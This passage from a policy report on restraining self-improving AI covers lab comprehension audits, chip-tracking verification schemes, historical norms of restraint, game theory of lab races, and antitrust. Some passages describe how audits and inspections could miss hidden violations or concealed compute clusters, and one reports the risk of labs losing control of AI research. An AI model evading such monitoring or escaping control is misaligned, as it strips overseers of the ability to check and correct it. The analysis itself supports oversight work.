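| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen random audits every three months would almost certainly expose a lab whose staff no longer understood a quarter of their work. They would be much less likely to catch a single violation. If a lab made 1,000 changes and hid one forbidden change among them, 17 audits would have a 1.7 percent chance of picking it.

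Bodkin and colleagues found some evidence that human attention to code changes is declining in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, changes with traceable AI use received about 36 percent as many reviewer comments per thousand lines of code as changes did in early 2024, and other changes received 46 percent as many. Fewer comments could partly reflect cleaner code, and the leading labs' private projects may differ.

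No lab has tried a comprehension audit, and the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit evaluators do not include testing what staff understand. Because a team could prepare answers in advance, the auditors would give little notice. A team that understands its work could still exceed a compute cap or use a model during its waiting period, so these audits suit a rule about human involvement better than a rule about speed.

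### Checks between countries

A government that restrained its own labs would want to know whether other governments were doing the same. Amodei lists verification among the main challenges of any global agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the proposed treaty for a halt, contains the most detailed verification scheme. The scheme relies on tracking chips, which is feasible partly because the chips come from a small number of suppliers.

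Intelligence agencies and police would first locate existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity consumption and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Large groups of chips would have to be kept in monitored facilities, where inspectors would initially have continuing physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could show what kind of work they were doing, but these mechanisms still need to be developed. Countries could also demand visits to sites they suspected, known as challenge inspections.

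A rival could still hide a modest cluster. A banned training run would take two years on the 16 H100 chips that the treaty would leave unmonitored, but only about 12 days on a thousand. A thousand chips would cost around $30 million at 2025 prices, which is little for a state, and would draw about 0.7 megawatts, roughly as much as several hundred American homes. Inspectors would have much more trouble finding a cluster of that size than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

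The treaty's monitoring starts with determining whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. An agent doing AI research runs on an existing model, so measuring only the type of computation could fail to distinguish it from a chatbot serving customers. Inspectors would need to see what the agent was writing to tell the two apart, and few governments would show a rival the research their best models were doing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

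These checks between states are all still proposals, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. It also wants national AI institutes to develop the technical tools for verification together, so that governments could check compliance if they later decided to set a limit.

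## When have norms of restraint held for other technologies?

Governments and scientists have agreed several times to hold back from a dangerous technology, usually with weaker means of checking on one another than people now propose for AI. Some of these agreements held and others failed badly.

### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the standard account of how norms arise, divides the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, advocates called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. For example, the Geneva banker Henry Dunant saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, then helped found what became the Red Cross and helped bring about a treaty protecting wounded soldiers and medical staff.

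If the advocates win over enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point and others follow quickly. Finnemore and Sikkink call this second stage a cascade. Governments that join during a cascade often face little pressure at home to join but want other countries' approval. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

Women's suffrage followed this pattern. The first 20 countries took from 1848 to 1930 to adopt it, and about 48 more adopted it in the next 20 years. Many of these later countries lacked the strong women's movements that most early adopters had.

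Finnemore and Sikkink offer two tentative criteria for the tipping point. A cascade rarely begins before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Which states adopt it also matters. A state is critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state's support, or if the state has unusual moral standing. In the campaign against anti-personnel landmines, about 60 states, roughly a third, supported a ban by May 1997. France and Britain, which both made mines, backed it that year, and by December the number of states supporting the treaty had doubled. South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela was also influential. The cascade happened even though the United States refused to join.

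The first criterion is of limited use for self-improving AI, because sixty-five governments without a frontier lab could condemn the closed loop and no lab would have to change anything. The second applies more directly, since a few companies, and the governments able to restrain them, could defeat the norm by refusing to adopt it.

Norms seem to spread more easily when they are clear, resemble norms people already accept, and protect innocent people from bodily harm with an obvious cause. The political scientist Richard Price disputes that the nature of the harm explains much, since chemical weapons are no more terrible than many weapons that remain legal. Many campaigns also fail. Some of the people who won votes for women campaigned just as hard against alcohol, but that campaign never reached a tipping point. Norms that have spread widely can also lose support. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia,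 Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria that copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971, the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object that the combined DNA might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg asked other scientists what they thought, and that autumn he postponed the part of the experiment that worried them.

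Berg's decision to give up his experiment did not bind other scientists. According to TIME's *DOOMSDAY*, some of those who later asked for the materials wanted to do the same type of experiment. Berg was shocked, and in April 1974 he met a few colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss what to do.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues called on scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Scientists could continue other gene-splicing work, though Berg and colleagues urged them to think carefully before using animal DNA. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated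 risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year, so they were not asking anyone to stop indefinitely.

The pause had no inspectors, but a biologist would have gained very little by breaking it in secret. Scientists earn credit by publishing a discovery first and letting others confirm it, so a violator would have had to confess or give up the credit. Many also depended on public grants. Pausing was a real sacrifice in such a competitive field, but it lasted only about seven months, and hardly any industry existed yet to lose money.

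Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says that everyone observed the pause, despite widespread dismay. He is hardly neutral, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports the same.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They had stopped the experiments that could show whether the danger was real, and containment gave them a way to resume. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories, and the biologist Sydney Brenner pressed for weakened organisms that could not survive outside the lab.

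On the last morning, the participants agreed by a large majority to resume work under safeguards. The four or five people who voted against the final statement included James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the letter calling for the pause. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for the laboratories the government supported. Fredrickson, who became the institutes' director later that year, says nobody substantially relaxed those rules until the end of 1978.

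By 2004, according to Berg, scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. Nobody could have known in 1974 that the feared hazards would not appear, so a seven-month delay to work out how to proceed was reasonable, even if it could seem unnecessary in hindsight. The four years of strict rules that followed were a greater burden.

Berg doubts that the same approach would settle later controversies. In 1974 the scientists raised the alarm themselves and had a plan before an organised opposition could form. He thinks a similar conference would fail on questions where people have money at stake or disagree deeply about morals.

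### The taboo on using nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although American leaders in the 1950s expected such weapons to become ordinary. In 1956, Admiral Arthur Radford, the most senior US military officer, predicted that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them.

No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, attributes this partly to a taboo on using them first. Popular movements, countries without nuclear weapons and the United Nations did much to create the taboo, while the American government resisted it because it wanted to keep the option of using them. The taboo is an encouraging precedent for people who want to restrain powerful companies or states, though it took decades to develop.

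The taboo against using nuclear weapons covers small battlefield weapons as well as large bombs, and a nuclear explosion in war would be impossible to hide. A taboo this broad was not inevitable. Military officials argued that weapons should be judged by how they were used, and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons became harder to defend as designers made smaller bombs.

Sceptics think fear of retaliation explains most of the nuclear restraint. Tannenwald replies that leaders also held back when they had little retaliation to fear. Her book *The Nuclear Taboo* examines American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, as well as the bombing of Japan. *Atomic Aversion* (2013), by the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, reports a survey experiment that found only a weak aversion to nuclear use among Americans. Their answers depended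 mostly on whether the weapons would be militarily useful. The public does not make these decisions, but a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons might meet less resistance at home than the word "taboo" suggests.

The taboo leaves nuclear-armed states free to build weapons and prepare to use them, which makes it much easier to comply with. In *The threat of nuclear weapons is greater than ever*, the former Australian foreign minister Evans (2026) counts more than 12,200 warheads in nine countries, all of which are modernising or enlarging their arsenals. The United States and Russia made deep cuts after the Cold War, but the last treaty limiting their forces expired on 5 February 2026.

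Partial limits on development have had mixed results. Woolf (2026) explains in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The ban addressed public fears about radioactive fallout, but testing continued underground and the arsenals kept growing. An AI limit that covered only release could fail in the same way.

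The taboo is now under strain. In August 2026, the Pentagon was planning guidance that would put more emphasis on smaller nuclear weapons and limited strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Officials say the aim is to deter opponents from using smaller nuclear weapons.

### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

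The first treaty on biological weapons, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, prohibited only their use. The Soviet Union joined in 1928 and, as NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* explains, pursued an offensive programme anyway, since the treaty did not forbid developing the weapons.

A broader ban became possible in November 1969, when the United States announced that it was ending its offensive programme. Britain proposed a treaty, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. The convention now has 189 members, according to the *Biological Weapons Convention* page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

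*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site inspections from Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

At the end of 1971, just before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, and several plants stood ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war approached.

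The programme violated the treaty from the day it took effect in March 1975. In 1979, anthrax from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when the director of one of the main research institutes defected to Britain. The American and British governments then raised the matter as many as fifteen times in just over a year, but the programme continued. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed to inspections. The planned inspections of military laboratories never took place, and those laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

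Leitenberg also describes an American blunder in which a double agent working for American intelligence told the Soviets that the US programme was continuing in secret after it had ended. Leitenberg doubts that this influenced the Soviet decision, but the Soviet Union had no way of confirming that the United States had really stopped. A lab that gave up self-improvement would have the same problem convincing its competitors.

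The norm against biological weapons persisted. The Soviet government lied about its programme because admitting it would have harmed its interests, and no government today openly claims a right to such weapons. But the norm was far too weak to stop a state that valued the weapons and could hide them.

### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments banned lasers designed to permanently blind soldiers, before these weapons had become common on the battlefield. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and several countries were developing portable blinding lasers. Sweden and Switzerland had pushed for a ban since the 1980s. The Red Cross brought together experts on eye injuries and the law of war, and Human Rights Watch publicised American work on the weapons. The United States had resisted a ban, but changed its policy shortly before governments agreed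 on one.

Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. It also forbids transferring them, but not developing or making them. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily or attack optical equipment.

A breach of the ban on blinding lasers would leave victims with distinctive injuries that doctors could examine. More than 100 states have joined the ban, and no army is known to have used these weapons on a large scale. But armies gave up little, because they kept the lasers they needed most and had many other ways to disable an enemy. The ban is good evidence that countries can act before a weapon spreads, but weak evidence that they would give up something they considered decisive.

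### Edited embryos and mirror bacteria

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, sperm or egg so that the changes can pass to later generations. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that using it to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible "unless and until" the safety questions were resolved and there was broad agreement in society. Scientists could still edit embryos in the laboratory. OpenAI's Chris Lehane used the phrase "unless and until" about self-improving AI.

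Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He hoped to make them resistant to HIV, though there were established ways to prevent infection from their father. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, and some had tried to dissuade him, but none had warned the public. The story came out in November 2018 because a journalist found documents about the trial and He wanted recognition for his work.

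Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui's experiment. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In a 2020 survey of national policies, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries prohibited heritable genome editing, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. No other scientist has publicly claimed the birth of a gene-edited baby. The norm did not prevent He's experiment, but it may have discouraged others from repeating it.

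Most families lose little by observing the norm against heritable editing, since they can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by screening embryos. Commercial interest is growing, though. In 2025, the American company Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. If companies see a large market for edited embryos, the norm will be harder to maintain.

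Researchers working on mirror bacteria have tried to stop earlier. Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and life mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it escaped, it could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants.

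In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe. They asked funders not to support work towards creating these bacteria, but would let scientists continue making mirror-image molecules, some of which are useful as drugs. A few of the 38 scientists, including Adamala, had previously hoped to build mirror cells.

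Mirror bacteria resemble self-improving AI in that the evidence of danger is theoretical and one mistake could be irreversible. But the scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so hardly anyone had to abandon a valuable project, whereas AI labs already earn money from systems that do part of their research. It is also too early to say that the norm against mirror bacteria has held, because nobody has yet been able to break it.

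### Norms on use and norms on development

Norms against using a technology have held better than norms against developing one. The taboo on using nuclear weapons has lasted 81 years and the ban on blinding lasers 31, but the Soviet Union, one of the two superpowers, violated the ban on developing biological weapons from the beginning. Using a weapon leaves victims and evidence, while a laboratory developing a biological weapon may look much like one making vaccines.

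The pause on recombinant DNA did restrain research, but only for seven months and in a field where scientists wanted to publish. Restraint on the spread of nuclear weapons has lasted longer. The researcher Matthijs Maas estimates that states have pursued or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Only nine countries have the weapons now, which suggests that 22 to 29 programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. Inspectors could monitor the rare materials that a bomb requires, and many countries had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Even so, North Korea built weapons after breaking its promises and leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

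The line between use and development is less clear for self-improving AI. A ban on the closed loop resembles a norm on use because it restricts how a lab uses a model it already has. But the lab would be using that model to develop the next one internally, so the ban would also have the main weakness of a ban on development. Inspectors might be able to track advanced chips as they track uranium and plutonium, but this would work only if they could also tell what the chips were doing.

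### Are the successes picked in hindsight?

Looking only at the successes would be misleading, because norms of restraint have also failed many times. In 1899, governments at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and by the First World War several of them were bombing cities from the air. In the 1930s, major powers promised that their submarines would not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety, but they abandoned this rule early in the Second World War. Aircraft and submarines were extremely useful in war, and states stopped holding back once they expected an advantage from using them.

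Maas (2022) argues in *Paths Untaken* that hindsight also misleads in the opposite direction. People remember the weapons that countries built and forget those they abandoned. His examples include "death dust" weapons, which would have spread radioactive material, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. People tend to assume that an abandoned project was never practical, even if its supporters thought otherwise at the time.

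Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need much more analysis. Their causes vary widely. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The Soviet Union abandoned an early computer network after political infighting. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in America partly to buyers thinking petrol cars more masculine, though poor batteries surely mattered too. Only a few of his cases involve people giving up something they wanted because they thought it too dangerous.

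We also cannot infer how often restraint works from a list of successes, since 160 successes would be impressive out of 200 attempts but not out of 2,000. The nuclear programmes are more informative than most of Maas's examples because he counts the programmes that continued as well as those that stopped.

The objection about commercial value is harder to answer, because none of these cases shows companies giving up, for years, a technology that was already highly profitable. Blinding lasers and mirror bacteria offered little profit, and recombinant DNA became a large industry only after the pause. Maas says that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these features weak or absent in AI. He still thinks the record is better than self-interest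 alone would predict, which is a fair reading of the nuclear cases.

### Conditions that favoured restraint

Several conditions recur in the cases where restraint held, and each suggests a question that someone could answer about AI.

| Condition | Evidence from the cases | What to find out about AI |
|---|---|---|
| People can recognise the forbidden act | Any nuclear explosion in war breaks the taboo; civilian biology can resemble weapons work | Would independent experts with the same records agree on whether a lab had crossed the line? |
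| Breaches come to light | Biologists had to publish to get credit; the Soviet programme ran for 14 years before a senior defector exposed it | How long could a lab break the limit before an outsider found out? |
| People able to do the work ask for restraint and stop first | Berg postponed his own experiment; the United States ended its weapons programme before the treaty | Which labs have already given something up, and did they wait for their rivals? |
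| The critical actors join | France and Britain backed the landmine ban; the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty but did not comply | Which labs and governments could defeat the norm alone, and how many observe it? |
| Restraint is cheap or brief | The DNA pause lasted seven months; armies kept their other lasers | How much revenue, research speed or military advantage would a lab or state lose, and for how long? |
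| A safer alternative provides much of the benefit | Weakened organisms let gene splicing resume; embryo screening helps most families avoid genetic disease | How much can labs achieve with people still checking and approving the research? |
| Someone can impose a penalty | Funders controlled grants; a Chinese court imprisoned He | Who could withhold chips, money, customers or permission from a lab that broke the norm? |

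No case met every condition, and there are too few cases to turn the number of conditions met into a probability. Meeting one condition can sometimes make up for missing another. The DNA pause worked without inspectors because biologists published their results, and the nuclear taboo has lasted despite the weapons' enormous military value because nobody could hide their use. Restraint failed in the case of the Soviet biological programme, which had high military value and was easy to conceal. A closed loop inside an AI lab could have both features, so the second and fifth questions in the table are the most urgent.

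## Why would a lab or a state hold back when its rivals might not?

A lab that kept people in charge of its AI research would lose some speed, and it could not easily check whether its competitors had done the same. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps identify when holding back would still make sense.

### A race between two labs

Suppose labs A and B each decide whether to hold back from the closed loop or race towards it. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with A's first in each pair.

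| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

When two labs, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back, a lab that races alone takes customers and staff from the other. If both race, neither gains a lead and both spend more. If each lab ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, though both would have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because a lab that believed its rival's promise would still gain by breaking its own.

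Now suppose that any racing, by one lab or both, brings a catastrophe with probability $p$, which leaves both labs with −10 in place of their other payoffs. A lone racer can then expect

$$4(1-p) - 10p = 4 - 14p$$

This drops below 3 once $p$ exceeds 1/14, or about 7 percent. Above that level, a lab that is sure its rival will hold back does best to hold back too.

But if B is racing, A can expect $2 - 12p$ from racing and $1 - 11p$ from holding back. Racing is better by $1 - p$, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. B has already exposed both labs to the danger, so A can only decide whether to share the benefits. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

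A's decision now depends on its confidence in B. If $q$ is the probability that B holds back, A should hold back when

$$q > \frac{1-p}{13p}$$

| Chance of catastrophe | Lone racer expects | Each expects if both race | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 5% | 3.3 | 1.4 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 10% | 2.6 | 0.8 | 69% |
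| 20% | 1.2 | −0.4 | 31% |
| 50% | −3 | −4 | 8% |

Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the labs see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma, though, assurance would make no difference. If assurance would persuade the labs to slow down, their situation is closer to a stag hunt, and embedded evaluators or records of computing power could help provide that assurance.

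Labs also choose more than once. In the version without a catastrophe, a lab that breaks a truce gains 1 that round. If its rival then races too, the first lab loses 1 in every later round. A lab therefore does at least as well by holding back, as long as each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. Self-improvement could undermine this incentive, since a lab that gained a decisive lead in one round would no longer care how its rival responded.

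### Whether the risks add up

In a November 2026 analysis, Conitzer gives each player a benefit of 1 for starting recursive self-improvement. Each start also does expected damage $r$ to both players. If both start and the damage adds up, each gets $1 - 2r$. If only one starts, it gets $1 - r$ and the other gets $-r$.

| Expected damage | Conitzer's example | Best choice for each player | Result |
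|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1/4 | Start | Both are better off than if neither had started |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 3/4 | Start | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 1 | 3/2 | Don't start, whatever the other does | Both hold back |

Conitzer then assumes the opposite, that self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, so a second player adds no danger. With $r$ at 3/2, this is also a stag hunt. He compares it to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but if one does, the other may as well light one too, since the house will burn down anyway if it is flammable. Conitzer finds it odd that the neighbours would end up lighting candles, because the natural default is to light none. His best explanation is that they used to light tiny candles safely and kept up the habit when only large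 ones were for sale.

The illustration with labs A and B matches this second model once $p$ passes 7 percent, because in both, one racer is as dangerous as two. When the risk is low, Conitzer's players benefit if both race, but labs A and B do worse if both race, even when there is no danger, because much of what one lab gains comes from the other.

The assumption about how risks add up matters more than the exact payoffs. If each racing lab brought its own independent chance of catastrophe, and that chance exceeded 1/12, or about 8 percent, A would do better to hold back even if B raced, so it would need no assurance about B. Risks would be independent if disasters came mainly from careless work at particular labs, and would overlap if every lab relied on the same flawed method of controlling its models. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies in between. The less the risks overlap, the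 weaker the argument that a lab may as well race because somebody else will.

### Disagreement about the danger

Labs can fail to cooperate even if one of them is very worried. Suppose lab A puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and lab B puts it at 2 percent. B would race even if it were certain that A would hold back, because it expects a payoff of 3.7 from racing alone. Once A realises this, it races too, because it expects −0.4 from racing and −1.2 from holding back.

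B is also worse off when both sides race. By its own estimate it gets about 1.8, compared with 3 if both held back. B would therefore have a reason to sign an enforceable agreement, even though it thinks A's fears are exaggerated. Rivals can want a binding limit while disagreeing about the danger, but they have to come closer to agreement if the limit rests on trust.

Uncertainty about a rival's views can be enough to start a race. Suppose two labs both put the risk at 10 percent, but each thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other is an optimist who will race regardless. Each can be at most 60 percent confident that the other will hold back, but needs to be 69 percent confident to hold back itself. Both race, although they would have held back if they had known each other's estimates. Published risk assessments could therefore make restraint easier, if rivals believed them.

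Real estimates vary widely. In September, the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years above 10 percent, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). His colleague Amodei rejects the idea that the danger is a fixed probability, like a roll of the dice. Neither view provides a value for $p$, the extra risk from racing.

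People also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. If the loss were 100 instead of 10, a lab confident that its rival would hold back would do the same once the risk reached about 1 percent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10 percent to avoid falling behind a rival.

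### Investors and the stock market

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress, and the heads of rival labs quickly backed him. The following Monday, investors sold shares in companies that supply AI data centres. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported in *AI减速论”砸向芯片股* (2026) that Nvidia fell 3.4 percent and lost $176.6 billion in market value. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, fell more than 7 percent. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10 percent in Tokyo.

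One day's trading is weak evidence of what investors would do about a real limit. Nvidia's shares were already falling before the essay, and the company had gained $441.5 billion in market value on 27 August. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose because those companies might profit from spending less on AI. A slowdown threatens companies that buy chips less directly than it threatens a company that sells them.

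Labs have large bills to pay. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the application to sell shares to the public, on 26 October. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has about $131 billion on hand and has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. It could meet some of these commitments by using more of its chips to serve customers, but only if customers kept choosing its models over those of faster rivals.

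Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop" as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. He also reads Anthropic's S-1 filing as saying that it will not go beyond embedded evaluators unless the whole industry does. The company has since gone slightly further by adopting a 14-day waiting period. In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This warning may protect the company if shareholders later complain that it hid the danger, but it doesn't oblige the company to slow down.

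Public shareholders would have little direct power over that decision, because Anthropic's founders keep control through a special share. But those shareholders could still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduce the value of its staff's stock. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that safety concerns would delay his company's listing. Martin notes that both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion, and that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027. A government might therefore hesitate to impose a limit that would hurt the wider economy.

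Amodei argues that competition can also reward restraint, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people have done this. In the game, this would raise the payoff for holding back alone. But his evidence is his own experience of hiring, and a rival can copy a safety test much more easily than it can give up its best research tool. He also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

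Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently ahead. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader most. Even if Amodei is sincere, his competitors may have good reason to distrust his proposal.

### The fear that China would gain

American labs often say that they cannot stop because China would continue. Feith (2026) told the Senate banking committee in June that America "must win the AI race with China". In a paper on how the competition might look in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing AI. The company says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips.

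A lead gives a country some room to slow down. Scher and colleagues estimate America's lead at about six months. In Gould and Bostock's model, a 60-day waiting period would cause a delay of 126 days, which would use up about two-thirds of that lead if Chinese labs kept to their present pace. Fear of China is therefore a much better argument against a long pause by one country than against a short wait. But both estimates are uncertain, and Feith warned that smuggling and loopholes are weakening the export controls.

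Amodei would keep the controls while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Tighter controls make waiting less risky for the United States because they help preserve its lead. They could also make a joint limit less attractive to China, whose leaders might see the limit as a way to keep their country permanently in second place.

The argument for beating China also assumes that the winner would control what it built. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a country that let AI systems run AI research at full speed, with today's safeguards, would probably lose control of them, so reaching superintelligence first would not protect anyone. But a Chinese leader who put the risk of losing control at 2 percent would still want to race, and so would an American president who suspected that the Chinese leader believed this.

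### Antitrust law

Labs that wanted to reassure one another would need to talk, and American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by considering whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. An agreement to improve products more slowly could be illegal even if the companies made it for safety reasons.

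In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements, but that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to work on giving people confidence in the labs' safety. A company can do much of that work alone, for example by letting evaluators in, but a shared waiting period would be harder to arrange without legal protection.

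On 18 September, six days after the essay, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. They hope to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal deal by publicly endorsing Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI will escape human control if private agreements between powerful companies determine its safety.

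The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement, and American courts don't infer one merely because rivals behave alike. Agreeing in public that progress is too fast also falls short of setting a common speed. But companies' lawyers may now advise executives to say less, which would make it harder for labs to reassure one another. Before the suit, Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter labs from cooperating even where cooperation was clearly beneficial.

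In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One expert said that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Only one respondent seemed open to an exemption, because without one, explicit coordination would put the law on a slippery slope.

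Another expert doubted that agencies could legally balance safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected this defence. Labs that agreed to slow down because competition was making AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

Officials in Washington have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust protection, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. Hanley and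 Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Some senators, however, had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

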